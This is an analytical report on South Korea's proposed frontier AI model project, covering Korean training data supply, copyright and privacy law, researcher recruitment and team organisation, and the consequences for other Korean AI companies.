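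Amplification would let the ministry pay the owners of good text more per token. If it bought 100 billion tokens and had a model write nine variants of each passage, it would have a trillion tokens and could pay almost 8 won for each original one. The same book would then earn 800,000 won. This is still far below the HarperCollins price, but a publisher might consider it for an old title that no longer sells.

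The competition's rules were stricter and barred suppliers from selling text augmented with generative models such as ChatGPT for the teams' joint use. If the ministry drops that rule, it will have to decide which models may generate the text. American developers generally forbid customers to use their models' output to build a competitor. Using a Chinese open-weight model would avoid that problem, but a Korean model trained on a trillion tokens of Qwen's output would hardly be more independent than the model that got Naver Cloud eliminated.

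### One trillion tokens in a full training run

The purchase would cover only a small part of the data used to train a large model. These are the pretraining totals from the developers' technical reports. The three Korean models are those the competition's surviving teams entered for the first evaluation.

| Model | Developer | Pretraining tokens | 1 trillion as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.X K1 | SK Telecom | about 10 trillion | 10% |
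| K-EXAONE | LG AI Research | 11 trillion | 9% |
| Solar Open | Upstage | about 20 trillion | 5% |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 15.5 trillion | 6% |
| GLM-5 | Zhipu AI | 28.5 trillion | 4% |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 36 trillion | 3% |

Shin & Kim note that the 1.56 trillion tokens from the competition could in theory train a model of 70 to 80 billion parameters. That follows from a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter, from Hoffmann and colleagues' work. Developers now train models much longer, because a small, well-trained model is cheaper to run. Solar Open uses about 12 billion parameters for each token, and Upstage trained it on more than 1,600 tokens for each of those parameters.

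A frontier developer would therefore get most of its text elsewhere, mainly from the English-language web, program code and generated text. The trillion tokens could still matter a lot, because developers save their best material for the later stages of pretraining. Alibaba first trained Qwen3 on about 30 trillion general tokens, then on about 5 trillion with more science, code and reasoning. The purchased Korean text would make up a fifth of a later stage that size.

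### How much Korean text exists, and who has it

Korean makes up well under 1 percent of the pages in Common Crawl, the free archive of the public web from which most developers start, while English makes up more than 40 percent. Filtering and removing duplicates shrink the Korean part further. CulturaX, a cleaned multilingual collection from 2023, has about 25 billion Korean tokens out of 6.3 trillion. FineWeb2, a newer collection that Hugging Face described in a 2025 paper, has roughly 60 million Korean documents, probably less than 100 billion tokens.

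Korean companies hold much more Korean text privately. In 2021 Naver's researchers published a breakdown of the corpus used to train HyperCLOVA, the company's first large model. The breakdown is old, but it is still one of the few itemised accounts of a Korean corpus on this scale.

| Source | Tokens (billion) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Blogs | 273.6 | 49% |
| Online communities | 83.3 | 15% |
| News | 73.8 | 13% |
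| Comments | 41.1 | 7% |
| Questions and answers | 27.3 | 5% |
| Corpora of the National Institute of Korean Language | 6.0 | 1% |
| English and Japanese Wikipedia | 5.2 | 1% |
| Other | 51.5 | 9% |
| Total | 561.8 | 100% |

Ordinary users wrote about three quarters of this text, much of it on Naver's own services. Polyglot-Ko, a set of open Korean models from 2023, used a separate collection of 863 gigabytes, about four fifths of which was blog posts. Korea therefore has a fair amount of informal writing about restaurants, products and daily life. Long, carefully edited text is much scarcer, and a frontier model probably needs it more.

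At least until recently, Kakao controlled Daum, South Korea's second-largest portal, whose communities and news go back to the late 1990s. In January 2026, Kakao signed a preliminary agreement to transfer Daum's operator to Upstage in exchange for shares. The deal would give Upstage, one of the three remaining teams, a store of Korean text that its rivals lack.

Newspapers, book publishers and broadcasters own most of the edited text, though the portals have copies of much of the news. The state has statutes, court judgments, Assembly minutes, patents and administrative records. The National Institute of Korean Language, a government body, offers corpora for which it has already cleared the rights, but they are much smaller than the blogs, as the table shows.

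AI Hub, the state's download site for training data, became far more useful for language models on 27 August 2026, when the ministry released the competition's first-round data there, as 최 (2026) reported in *과기정통부, '독파모' 학습 데이터 29종 개방⋯1.56조 토큰 규모*. The data is not all natural Korean text. Upstage's trillion tokens alone are almost twice the whole HyperCLOVA corpus, and Upstage wrote in its technical report that it had synthesised 4.5 trillion tokens for Solar Open because good Korean text was scarce. At a generous guess, a single developer could gather several hundred billion tokens of natural Korean text after cleaning. If the ministry wanted its whole trillion to be new, human-written Korean, it probably could not find enough.

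### Why text is harder to pool than chips

A text archive is less useful to a developer that already has much of the same text, whereas a GPU does the same work for whoever rents it. Two archives of 100 billion tokens each may contain only 120 billion tokens of distinct text between them, because portals, newspapers and bloggers all have copies of the same articles. In the competition, a committee could make a supplier replace data that duplicated something already on offer. A GPU's owner also gets it back when the lease ends, but a company that has handed over a copy of its text cannot take back what a model has learned from it.

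A company's text is also worth most to its competitors. Naver has little reason to sell its blogs to a frontier developer led by SK Telecom unless the price makes up for the advantage it would lose. It might exchange them for shares, which is one practical argument for a special purpose company, but an archive would be even harder to value than a data centre.

A company that has a text often lacks the right to sell it. A newspaper may own its reporters' articles but not outside writers' columns or agency photographs. A portal has permission to display news and blogs, but whether that permission covers training depends on contracts and terms of service, most of which predate language models.

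The government therefore considered offering more than cash when it looked for data providers in 2025. Asia Business Daily's *"Collecting Training Data for Domestic AI"... Government Seeks Public-Private Data Providers* lists priority access to AI services, extra points in bids for other government projects, and help selling data through AI Hub. Ko Byoung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, told 김 in December that smaller manufacturers also need standard contracts and a security system to share data without giving away trade secrets. A standard contract would also help the frontier project, because a developer negotiating separately with hundreds of publishers would not finish before its chips arrived.

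The state's own records are easier to buy, though not always to use. Korean copyright law does not protect statutes or court judgments, but the courts remove names from judgments before releasing them to the public, and they charge 1,000 won a copy. For a judgment of 5,000 tokens, that is 0.2 won a token, a quarter of the frontier project's average price. ZDNet Korea reported that members and officials at a meeting of the National AI Strategy Committee on 6 November said a system for sharing public data would not be enough, because ministries also need money, people who can develop services, and ways to protect personal information.

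### Copyright

A licence is the safest route. It can specify what the developer may copy, for how long, and whether it may pass the data on. For publicly owned works, the culture ministry offers open licences, and in early 2026 it added types that make it easier to use the works for AI training. For privately owned works, the developer has to find each owner and agree on a price. This is feasible with a broadcaster but close to impossible with millions of bloggers.

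A developer without a licence can invoke fair use. Article 35-5 of the Copyright Act allows uses that do not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm its author's legitimate interests. Courts must consider the purpose of the use, the kind of work, the amount and importance of the part used, and the effect on the current or potential market for the work. Developers argue that a model learns patterns and does not replace the articles it was trained on. Rights holders answer that developers copy whole works for commercial products, and that every unpaid use harms the existing market for training licences.

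The frontier project could strengthen the rights holders' case. If the state spends hundreds of billions of won on licences, it will be hard to argue that no licensing market exists, and a smaller developer that trains on the same newspapers without paying will find fair use harder to prove. The ministry could limit this effect by buying licences that also cover other Korean developers.

Korea's fair use clause resembles the American one, so lawyers on both sides follow the American cases. In June 2025 a federal judge in California held that training on books was fair use for Anthropic, but keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. American rulings do not bind Korean courts, but the case gives the developer a good reason to record where each text came from.

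A text-and-data-mining exception would remove much of the uncertainty. It would let anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for computer analysis without asking the owner. Japan has had a broad exception since 2019 and Singapore since 2021. A Korean bill from January 2021 included one, but it lapsed in May 2024 when the Assembly's term ended. In December 2025 the National AI Strategy Committee revived the idea in a draft action plan. Under the draft, developers could train on works without prior consent and compensate the owners afterwards, an approach that became known as "use first, pay later".

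Organisations of writers, musicians, newspapers and broadcasters objected in January 2026 that an owner who cannot refuse has no bargaining power over the price. They also wanted developers to disclose what they had used. The objection about price is hard to answer, because somebody other than the owner would have to set the compensation. Developers can reply that foreign competitors have already trained on Korean web pages, so a strict rule would mostly hold back companies within reach of Korean courts. The committee can only recommend changes, and the Assembly would have to amend the Act. Ko still counted copyright among the unsolved problems on 3 December, the day after the budget vote.

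The three main terrestrial broadcasters, KBS, MBC and SBS, sued Naver in January 2025 for training HyperCLOVA and its successor HyperCLOVA X on their news without permission. They claimed copyright infringement and unfair competition. Naver distributes the broadcasters' news under contract, so it had copies, and the parties disagree about whether the contract covered training. A ruling on fair use would matter to the whole industry, but one based only on the contract would be of little use to a developer without such a contract.

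The same holders may still sell if asked. Naver Cloud's team in the competition assembled 520,000 broadcast videos with state support, according to 최, along with 2.34 million public ones. The broadcasters' conflict seems to be more about permission and price than about AI training itself, and a state with 800 billion won has something to offer on both.

### Personal data

Even with a copyright licence, a developer has to follow the Personal Information Protection Act when a text contains personal information, including information that someone has posted publicly. In 2024 the Personal Information Protection Commission, which enforces the Act, published guidance under which a company can train on publicly posted personal information without individual consent if it has a legitimate interest that clearly outweighs those people's rights. The company also has to take precautions, such as removing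 identity numbers and testing whether the model repeats private details.

A national project should not expect to use private messages, although they are probably the country's largest store of natural Korean. The start-up Scatter Lab trained its chatbot Lee Luda on about 9.4 billion sentences from KakaoTalk, Kakao's messaging service. At ten tokens a sentence, that is more text than all the news in the HyperCLOVA corpus. Some 600,000 people had uploaded the conversations to Scatter Lab's other apps, for instance to have them analysed for signs of affection. In April 2021 the commission ordered Scatter Lab to pay about 103 million won, mainly because those users had not agreed to have their messages used to train a chatbot.

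Eom wants Korean models to be improved with data from their actual use. This data could be valuable because it shows where a model fails on real Korean tasks. But users would have to know their data was being collected and be able to refuse, and government agencies that ask a model about citizens' cases should probably not contribute their conversations at all.

### How much Korean a strong Korean model needs

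The evidence suggests that Korean text is less of a bottleneck than its small share of the web implies, because models transfer much of what they learn from one language to another. KMMLU, a 2024 benchmark, has 35,030 multiple-choice questions in 45 subjects, taken from exams written in Korean. GPT-4 scored 59.95 percent and HyperCLOVA X 53.4 percent. The best open-weight model, from Alibaba's Qwen family, scored 50.5 percent, although Alibaba had trained it mainly on English and Chinese. Polyglot-Ko, trained almost entirely on Korean, did little better than guessing. It was much smaller and trained with far less compute, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of language, but it does show that training mostly on Korean was not enough to make up for those disadvantages.

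These models are all obsolete, but the pattern has lasted. In January 2026 LG AI Research reported that K-EXAONE scored a few points below DeepSeek's V3.2 on KMMLU-Pro, a test based on Korean professional licensing exams. Korean users do not seem to insist on a Korean model either. 안 cites survey data indicating that about 91 percent of people who used AI apps in Korea in October 2026 used ChatGPT.

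Korean text mattered more on questions about Korea. As the share of questions that required knowledge of Korean law, history or customs rose, GPT-4's lead on KMMLU shrank, while HyperCLOVA X continued to perform well. A model can learn chemistry from English textbooks, but few English pages explain how a Korean district office handles a building permit. For a model meant to serve Korean ministries, this favours spending on records and specialist text over more blogs.

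Adapting an existing model to Korean takes little text. In 2024 researchers at the travel company Yanolja added 8,960 Korean entries to the vocabulary of Upstage's SOLAR, a mainly English model with 10.7 billion parameters. They trained only the new entries at first and then gradually the rest of the model, using about 2 billion tokens. The resulting model, EEVE-Korean, led the open pretrained models on a Korean leaderboard that January. SOLAR already contained most of the knowledge the tests required and mainly had to learn to express it in Korean. The result is encouraging for language skills, but it isn't evidence that the method can fill gaps in a model's knowledge of Korea, since 2 billion tokens can hardly supply the missing facts.

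#### Repeating and rewriting text

A developer can also use the same Korean text more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues measured the cost of this in 2023 with about 400 training runs, on models of up to 9 billion parameters and as many as 900 billion tokens. They found that repeated text is worth

effective tokens = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*)),

where U is the number of different tokens, R the number of repetitions after the first pass, and R\* a constant of about 15.4 that describes how fast repetition loses its value. Four passes are worth 3.7 times as much as one, almost as good as new text. Ten passes are worth 7.8 times as much, and forty only about 15 times.

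Suppose a developer has 400 billion tokens of good Korean text and wants Korean to make up a tenth of a 15-trillion-token training run. Four passes over the text would give it 1.6 trillion tokens, about as useful as 1.5 trillion fresh ones, so it would meet the goal without buying more text. The experiments used mostly English web text and models much smaller than those Korea plans. Larger models memorise more easily and may tolerate less repetition, but the example leaves some room for error.

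Rewriting text may work better than repeating it. Moonshot AI tested this for Kimi K2 by training on encyclopedia-style text and then asking the model short factual questions. The model answered 23.8 percent correctly after ten passes over the original text, 27.4 percent after ten passes over a single version rewritten by a model, and 28.9 percent after one pass over each of ten different rewrites. The amount of text read was about the same in each case, so the varied wording seems to have helped the model remember facts. This is close to what Eom means by amplifying, and it is perhaps the best argument for his approach.

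The most relevant test for Korean is KORMo, an open model that researchers at KAIST, the science and technology university in Daejeon, published in October 2025. They trained the 10.8-billion-parameter model from scratch on Korean and English text, and about 69 percent of the Korean text was synthetic. Training remained stable, and the model performed about as well as similar open multilingual models. The researchers did not have enough natural Korean text to train an otherwise identical model on it alone, so KORMo shows only that training on mostly synthetic Korean text does no obvious damage at a size far below the frontier. Generated text also carries over the generating model's mistakes about Korea and cannot add facts missing from both that model and the seed text.

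#### What counts as a token

The amount of text in 1 trillion tokens depends on the model's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. A tokenizer built mainly for English breaks Korean words into many small pieces. When OpenAI introduced a new tokenizer with GPT-4o in 2024, its Korean sample sentence shrank from 45 tokens to 27, compared with 24 for the English version.

A tokenizer that needs fewer tokens for the same text makes a model cheaper to train and to run, including on long documents. LG AI Research enlarged K-EXAONE's vocabulary from about 100,000 entries to 150,000 partly for this reason. But because token counts differ between tokenizers, the ministry's price is ambiguous. At the rate of the sample sentence, text that a supplier counts as 1 trillion tokens with OpenAI's older tokenizer would be about 600 billion with the newer one. If the ministry pays by the token,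 it should name the tokenizer in the contract or, more simply, count characters.

### Whether other firms could use the data

After the competition's first evaluation, each team had to hand over everything it had built with the state's data budget, as a condition of the funding. The National Information Society Agency and a telecoms standards association checked the quality, looked for personal information and harmful content, and removed anything that licences did not allow them to share. Since August, anyone in Korea has been able to download the remaining 29 datasets for free.

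The teams had spent the money on different kinds of data. Upstage added 500,000 post-training examples to its bulk text. SK Telecom built multi-step reasoning problems in mathematics, science and law, and about 10,000 prompts that test a model's safety against Korean law and values. NC AI used technical documents from factories and recordings of citizens' complaints, and LG AI Research collected data for robots in Korean homes. A single developer would probably not have collected such varied data, and the project's successor can now use all of it. The ministry intends to release the second round's data in the same way.

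In 2025 the ministry set aside about 10 billion won for shared purchases of data that all the teams wanted, so that five teams would not each pay the same publisher. The state covered at most half the cost for large suppliers and up to three quarters for small ones. The August release contains only what the teams built, not the data they bought together. A publisher may well license its archive to five known companies but refuse to put it on a public website, where any future competitor could take it.

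The frontier project would face the same problem on a much larger scale, and without the old condition. 서 reported that the state would buy shares instead of giving a grant. Any data the developer bought would therefore belong to it, and other firms would have no claim to that data unless the investment contract gave them one. Private shareholders would probably resist such a clause, because exclusive data is one of the few assets of an AI company that lose value more slowly than its chips.

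The ministry could again separate the two kinds of data. It could require the developer to release what it builds, such as cleaned public records, expert-written problems and Korean tests, after a delay. In the competition, about seven months passed between the first evaluation and the release, which is a useful head start in this field. For licensed archives, the ministry could ask sellers for two prices, one covering only the frontier developer and one also covering the competition's finalists and other Korean firms. If the second price were only a little higher, buying the wider licence would also prevent the double payment that Choi Kyoung-jin warned Lee about in October.

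## Who would build the model

The science ministry can buy GPUs and license text, but it has no researchers to allocate. Nearly everyone in Korea who has trained a large language model works for a company that might bid for the frontier project or compete with the winner. Under Korea's Civil Act, an employer cannot transfer its right to an employee's labor to another company unless the employee consents. Each researcher therefore has to agree to join, and a secondment also requires the employer's agreement.

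### Hiring, secondment and consortium contracts

If the developer hires a researcher, it pays the wages and normally owns the code they write at work. It also gets the patents if the employment contract assigns them, though the inventor can claim compensation. Trained weights fit less easily into copyright or patent law, so companies mostly protect them as trade secrets. Hiring gives the developer the clearest control, but it is the hardest arrangement for the researcher, who may lose unvested stock options and might face a lawsuit over a non-compete clause. Some young men do research at start-ups in place of military service and cannot freely change companies.

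Secondment is easier to reverse. The researcher stays on the old employer's payroll, and the developer usually reimburses the wages. It is less clear who owns the researcher's code and inventions, because two companies direct the work, so the contract has to specify this. A long secondment also carries a legal risk, because Korean law requires companies to hire temporary agency workers they have used for more than two years, and seconded staff sometimes claim this right. In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled against employees whom an affiliate had seconded to SK Telecom, but a court might not treat a secondment between rivals the same way.

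In a consortium, each firm keeps and pays its own staff and contracts to deliver part of the work. The teams in the foundation model competition already work this way. SK Telecom's partners, for example, include the games company Krafton and the chip designer Rebellions. The arrangement suits work that one firm can finish and hand over, such as a dataset or the software for serving users, but it is a poor fit for pretraining because the researchers in charge of a run have to react to one another's results every day. Joint ownership would also complicate licensing later, since under Korean patent law each co-owner can use an invention but needs the others' consent to license it. It would be simpler for the developer to own the model outright and license it to its partners.

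### What the 25 billion won pays for

장 described the talent item in September as money for training people. A week later, mt.co.kr's *15 billion won per person, come back to Korea* (2026) published details from the ministry's own project document, which show that it is a recruitment programme. (The 15 billion in the translated headline is a slip for 1.5 billion.) The ministry wants to bring 20 leading Korean researchers and developers back from abroad. It calculated the budget as

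20 people × 1.5 billion won a year × 10/12 of a year = 25 billion won.

The ten months run from March to December, so the programme would start at the same time as the frontier project. The 1.5 billion won can cover research costs as well as pay, and both the amount and the number of people may change. The programme is due to run until 2030 with 25 billion won a year. From 2028 it will have to pay for twelve months instead of ten, so the same sum will support only 16 or 17 people at the full rate.

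The state plans to put the money into the Korea Development Bank, which will invest it in AI companies. The document lists companies developing independent AI models as recipients, so some of the 20 could go to LG AI Research, SK Telecom or Upstage even if none of them leads the frontier project. If the three shared all 20 equally, each would get six or seven.

The number of researchers that 25 billion won could pay depends mostly on where they would otherwise work. The table covers a full year of pay and excludes research costs and employers' contributions.

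| Pay level | Won per year | Researchers for 25 billion won |
|---|---|---|
| Senior researcher at a large Korean firm (assumed) | 200 million | 125 |
| Starting pay at an American technology giant, about $400,000 | 540 million | 46 |
| The programme's budget per person | 1.5 billion | 16 |
| Xiaomi's reported offer to Luo Fuli, who worked on DeepSeek-V2 | 2 billion | 12 |
| Senior researcher at a leading American laboratory, $2 million with shares (assumed) | 2.7 billion | 9 |

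The $400,000 figure comes from a report by Korea's Software Policy & Research Institute, which aimatters.co.kr summarised. The ministry could easily outbid that with an offer of 1.5 billion won, but it could not outbid the offers the best-known researchers get. A returning researcher might also earn several times as much as Korean colleagues doing similar work, who would notice the difference.

The talent item is small, but the developer could also pay wages from the matching private investment. A team of 200 people costing 300 million won each would need 60 billion won a year, or 1.3 percent of that investment if it comes to 4.7 trillion won. Even 20 people at the assumed American senior rate would cost 54 billion won a year.

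Private investors may not pay their whole share in cash. In ordinary state research programmes in Korea, companies can count some of their existing staff's wages towards their contribution. If the ministry allows this here, the project would have less new money for hiring. The call for applications should specify how much of the private share has to be cash.

### How many people could do the work

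Korea's model builders work for several employers. The research institute of the steel group POSCO, citing Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, counts five notable Korean models in 2025, from LG AI Research, Naver, SK Telecom, Upstage and NCSoft. This put Korea third in the world, behind the United States with 50 and China with 30. Most of the Korean models were medium-sized, with around 30 billion parameters, so few people in the country had experience with much larger training runs before the competition.

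The author lists of technical reports give a rough idea of team sizes.

| Developer | Model and year of the report | People named |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3, 2024 | about 200, including about 150 in research and engineering |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2, 2025 | about 170 |
| Alibaba's Qwen team | Qwen3, 2025 | about 60 core contributors |
| Naver | HyperCLOVA X, 2024 | several hundred |
| LG AI Research | EXAONE 4.0, 2025 | about 40 |
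| Kakao | Kanana, 2025 | about 30 |
| Motif | Motif 2.6B, 2025 | about 25 |
| Upstage | SOLAR 10.7B, 2023 | about 20 |

These numbers are not strictly comparable. Naver seems to have credited almost everyone who contributed to the product, while other companies named only the core team. Such lists often include interns and omit the engineers who keep the cluster running. The teams have also changed since. SK Telecom probably has several dozen people doing similar work, and Upstage's team must have grown considerably since 2023.

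Allowing for this, perhaps 200 to 400 people in Korea have worked directly on training a large language model. A team the size of DeepSeek's, with 150 researchers and engineers, would need between a third and three quarters of them, and a team the size of Kakao's would need about a tenth. Chips are different because Nvidia can make more within a year, and the developer's 10,000 do not have to come out of another Korean company's data centre.

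The wider pool of AI workers is much larger but less useful for this purpose. According to asiae.co.kr, the Bank of Korea estimated that the country had about 57,000 AI professionals in 2024, who earned only about 6 percent more than comparable workers. The bank's economists used online profiles, mainly from LinkedIn, and the work histories of about 1.1 million people. These profiles don't show whether someone who lists machine learning as a skill could fix a failing training run. Ordinary companies want these people too. In a survey reported in asiae.co.kr's *8 Billion KRW per College to Foster Top AI Talent*, 81.9 percent of 2,354 Korean AI companies said they were short of staff.

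### Leaving and returning

The same Bank of Korea study found that more AI professionals left South Korea than arrived in every year from 2010 to 2024 except 2020, according to The Korea Times' *Korea sees brain drain of AI talent amid low wage premium* (2025). By 2024, about 11,000 Koreans with AI skills were working abroad, roughly one for every five AI professionals at home. The ministry's 20 places are few by comparison, but most of those 11,000 people have never built a frontier model.

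Korean debates also cite Stanford's AI Index, which put Korea's net loss in 2024 at 0.36 AI professionals per 10,000 LinkedIn members, the unit given by The Korea Times (2025). The loss was 0.30 the year before, according to asiae.co.kr, which gives the unit as 100,000 people, probably by mistake. Two other reports use the same 0.36. One says that Korea is the fourth-largest net exporter of AI talent among the 38 OECD countries, and asiae.co.kr's *The More Capable, the More They Leave"... Korea's AI Talent Outflow Worsens* says that it ranks 35th of 38. These reports almost certainly rely on a single measurement. The net loss is also small, at 36 people per million members. LinkedIn is less common in Korea than in most rich countries, and people who want to work abroad have more reason to join it, so the true rate could be quite different.

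According to asiae.co.kr, Boston Consulting Group found that 26 percent of about 33,000 AI specialists who moved between countries went to the United States. Less than 1 percent, or fewer than 330 people, went to Korea. If that is right, persuading 20 top researchers to come in one year would be a considerable success.

In science and engineering more broadly, a Bank of Korea survey of more than 2,700 people found that 42.9 percent of those working in Korea said they were considering a job abroad within three years. The share was 70 percent among people in their twenties and thirties. But according to asiae.co.kr, only 5.9 percent had concrete plans, so the larger figures mostly measure dissatisfaction. Stanford REAP's *Without Securing Talent, Korea Has No Future* finds that 56 Seoul National University professors moved abroad in four years.

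Young people who are thinking of leaving Korea may matter more to the frontier project than the stars who have already left. In 2025 Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 DeepSeek authors and found that more than half had studied and worked only in China. Returning researchers could still bring Korea something it lacks, especially experience with training runs on tens of thousands of chips, but 20 of them cannot replace a domestic team.

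### One team or a merged one

DeepSeek and Moonshot are also the best evidence that Korea does not need to merge its laboratories. Both made models near the frontier with no more than about 200 named contributors, and Motif probably had a far smaller team when it succeeded on benchmarks in August. If one existing Korean team received the chips and hired another 50 or 100 people over a year, it would be about as large as the Chinese teams were.

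The case for merging is that Korea's experience is spread across several companies. LG, SK Telecom and Upstage have each trained a model of more than 100 billion parameters in the competition, and each has presumably made expensive mistakes that the others could avoid. By Tadepalli's formula, doubling the number of researchers on the same cluster would make progress about 46 percent faster (a factor of 2^0.55). This assumes that the added researchers are as good as the first ones and lose no time coordinating.

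Researchers from rival laboratories would lose some of their effectiveness in a merged team. Each laboratory has its own training code, tokenizer and ways of testing new ideas, and much of what its researchers know is not written down, such as how to tell whether a sudden rise in the training loss will pass or means the run is failing. A merged team would have to choose one set of tools, and about half of its members would have to learn them. The rivals would also have to agree on who leads, and researchers who expect to return to their old employers would have a reason to save their best ideas for later.

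Google merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, in April 2023 and released the first Gemini models that December, which suggests that these problems are manageable under one owner. But both laboratories already belonged to Google and used its chips, and they were not going to compete with each other again. Korean companies joining a special purpose company would have none of these advantages.

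A merger that delayed the work by five months would cancel the estimated gain from giving one developer all the chips instead of half. The delay might do less damage if the Vera Rubin GPUs arrive late, since the team could sort out its tools on older machines while it waits. Still, the ministry can concentrate the chips without merging the staff. The safer choice is probably to let one existing team lead the project and hire people who want to join, and to use consortium contracts for work that is easy to separate.

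The National AI Research Lab, headed by KAIST professor Kim Kee-eung, brings researchers together in another way. It links 45 laboratories at four universities, and their roughly 200 graduate researchers work on shared problems while staying at their own institutions. Kim wrote in his November column that investment can increase computing power and data, but that people don't stay without an environment that challenges them. This arrangement would be hard to copy among companies, because they often want to hide results that academics would want to publish.

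Kim also partly disagrees with the project's priorities. Professors at his centre concluded that Korea would struggle to compete on the scale of computing and capital, and should look for a place in basic technology, including ways around the cost of ever larger models. On 3 December he told 김 that he feared basic technology would still not get enough investment. He said that catching up matters, but that he also wanted the government to pay attention to young researchers and students.

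Kim leads a state-funded research centre, so he has an interest in how the government divides the money. The budget does support young people. According to 장, the September proposal raised support for top early-career AI researchers from 34 billion to 54 billion won and funding for AI-centred universities from 118 billion to 185 billion. *AI 인재양성 위해 대학·기업 1천여명 한자리에...'2026 대한민국 AI 혁신인재 커넥트' 개최* (최, 2026) also lists AI graduate schools and fellowships that the ministry runs. But a scholarship is of limited use to a student who wants to study large models and has no access to a large cluster.

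In the same article by 김, Ko Byoung-chul of Keimyung University suggested that retired AI experts mentor university and small-company projects. This could help factories adopt AI but would do little for the frontier project, because large language models are too new for many of their builders to have retired. His other proposal is more relevant to it. He wants some of the state's GPUs reserved for university laboratories and small firms. Two percent of the planned 10,000 would be 200 GPUs, one for each graduate researcher at Kim's centre.

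## What the choice means for Korea's other AI firms

Most of the companies that have built large models in Korea will not lead the frontier project, and some depend on the state far more than others. Naver plans to acquire tens of thousands of GPUs itself, while Motif would struggle to pay for a thousand. The table shows the position each group will be in after the competition's third evaluation in February 2027.

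| Firms | State support after February 2027 | Access to the frontier project |
|---|---|---|
| The two finalists | About 1,000 GPUs each until the end of 2027 | May apply; any bonus undecided |
| The team that loses in February | No more GPUs from the competition | May apply |
| Kakao and KT | Subsidies for running "AI for Everyone", the free public chatbot service | May apply |
| Motif and NC AI | Partners in KT's part of that service | May apply |
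| Naver Cloud | None from either programme; bid in August for a state cybersecurity model | May apply |
| Other start-ups | Only programmes open to everyone | Promised fair access, but no rule yet |

Each finalist's GPUs are worth about 80 billion won for the year, at the rental price Choi Dong-won gave in August. If the finalists stay out of the frontier project, they can spend the year adapting their models to particular industries. Ryu told Ahn that he was still considering whether to support them in the same way as before. Given the ministry's later clarification, they can probably rely on the amount of support, though its form may change.

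The team that loses in February will have to find the 80 billion won elsewhere. LG or SK could afford it, but for Upstage it would be a serious expense.

If the ministry opens applications in December, all three teams will also have to choose partners two months before they know which of them has lost. A company that joined a consortium led by Upstage, for example, might learn in February that the ministry had ranked its leader last of three and would use that result in choosing the developer. Cautious partners may wait or ask for the right to withdraw. The ministry could let applicants change partners after the results, but the Korea Development Bank would then have even less time for its review.

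The firms outside the competition have said little about the frontier project. Their clearest statements date from January, when the ministry offered a second chance to enter. Naver Cloud and NC AI said they respected the ministry's decision and would not try again, and Kakao said it was "not considering a renewed challenge", according to asiae.co.kr. Many people in the industry thought another attempt offered too little benefit for the risk, according to Financial News' *Backlash after 'Team Korea AI' loses in first round* (2026). These refusals are weak evidence of what the firms will do now, because the new investment is more than a hundred times the value of one team's GPUs in the third round. KT and Kakao also have less need to win, because they can sell foreign models through their partnerships with Microsoft and OpenAI. None of these firms appears to have announced a bid by early December,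 which is unsurprising because the terms had not been published.

Ryu has promised start-ups a fair chance, and 凤凰网 reports that the government hopes start-ups, large companies, universities and researchers can all play leading roles. A single developer is unlikely to have room for all of them to lead. The matching requirement is a bigger obstacle for start-ups than any bias among the evaluators, since few could raise 4.7 trillion won before applying. It would help if the ministry let start-ups compete on their technical plans and look for investors after being shortlisted.

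### Access to GPUs

Other firms will probably feel the shortage most from March 2027 until the Vera Rubin chips arrive, which could be as late as spring 2028. During that time, the frontier developer would use GPUs the state already has. If it took all the GPUs left after the finalists' share, other firms would depend largely on the 8,000 that the ministry plans to lease. The developer could return the older GPUs once the new chips were running.

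The choice matters little to Naver or SK, each of which has its own plans for tens of thousands of Nvidia GPUs, but Motif is much more exposed. When reporters asked in August whether the government would help Motif after its elimination, Ryu said that it could apply to other programmes but that a special measure for one company would be inappropriate, 안 reported. AI for Everyone is a poor substitute because its operators share 512 GPUs in 2026 and need them to answer users' questions, which leaves few for training.

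### Loss of staff

A developer with trillions of won can offer researchers higher pay and a much larger cluster. If it hired five people from Motif, it would take about a fifth of the roughly 25 named in that company's 2025 technical report. Losing five people would affect Naver much less, since its report names several hundred.

There appear to be no published figures on how many researchers left after any of the rounds, so the size of this effect is a guess. An industry official told Nam that the competition had enlarged the pool of talent, which would partly offset the losses. The timing is worst for the team that loses in February, because it would lose its state GPUs just before the frontier developer began hiring. That would give its researchers who want to train large models two reasons to leave.

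### Stigma and share prices

Ryu admitted in October that the competition had "created a stigma for companies that were eliminated", Nam reported. He said the ministry had known of the risk from the start but saw no way to avoid it because it had to overcome a shortage of resources through intense competition. The official who spoke to Nam described the same worry, that people would take elimination as a sign of weak technology.

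In August Ryu declined to say how Motif scored on each part of the evaluation, partly because the details might harm the company. But without the scores, customers know only that Motif lost. Publishing them might have helped Motif, given its strong benchmark results. Bae also said that month that the competition's evaluation system was "lagging behind global standards", which gives customers some reason to discount the result.

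Naver is the best-documented case. The ministry excluded it over its model's independence, not its quality, but the decision still added to doubts about Naver's competitiveness in the market, according to Nam (2026), in *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public*. The Investor reported that Naver's chief executive, Choi Soo-yeon, told investors that the company saw no impact on its AI business and did not think the result reflected its technology. She had an incentive to say so, but Naver's later investment plans at least suggest that the elimination did not make it retreat from AI.

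Share prices provide only correlational evidence of stigma, and it is weak. The Korea Times' *AI leaders Naver, Kakao struggle despite KOSPI's record-breaking rally* (2026) compares prices at the start of the year with those on 16 January, the day after the ministry eliminated Naver Cloud. Naver had gained just over 1 percent and Kakao had lost 4.7 percent, while the KOSPI, Korea's main share index, had risen by about 14 percent. But nearly all of that period came before the announcement, and Kakao did worse than Naver although it was not in the January evaluation. Chip makers, which gained from the AI boom, also drove much of the index's rise.

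Naver's shares also move sharply for other reasons. They rose 9 percent on 8 June after the company announced a data centre partnership with Nvidia, then fell more than 10 percent the next morning as investors took profits, according to Han (2026), in *'Jensen Huang effect' lasts just one day as Naver shares plunge*. On 23 November they fell more than 7 percent in early trading, which 김 (2026), in *[특징주] 네이버, 목표주가 잇단 하향에 7%대 급락…본업 둔화 우려*, attributes to slower growth in the core business and the cost of investing in AI and commerce. Such swings would make it very hard to detect an effect of one or two percent from losing a government contest.

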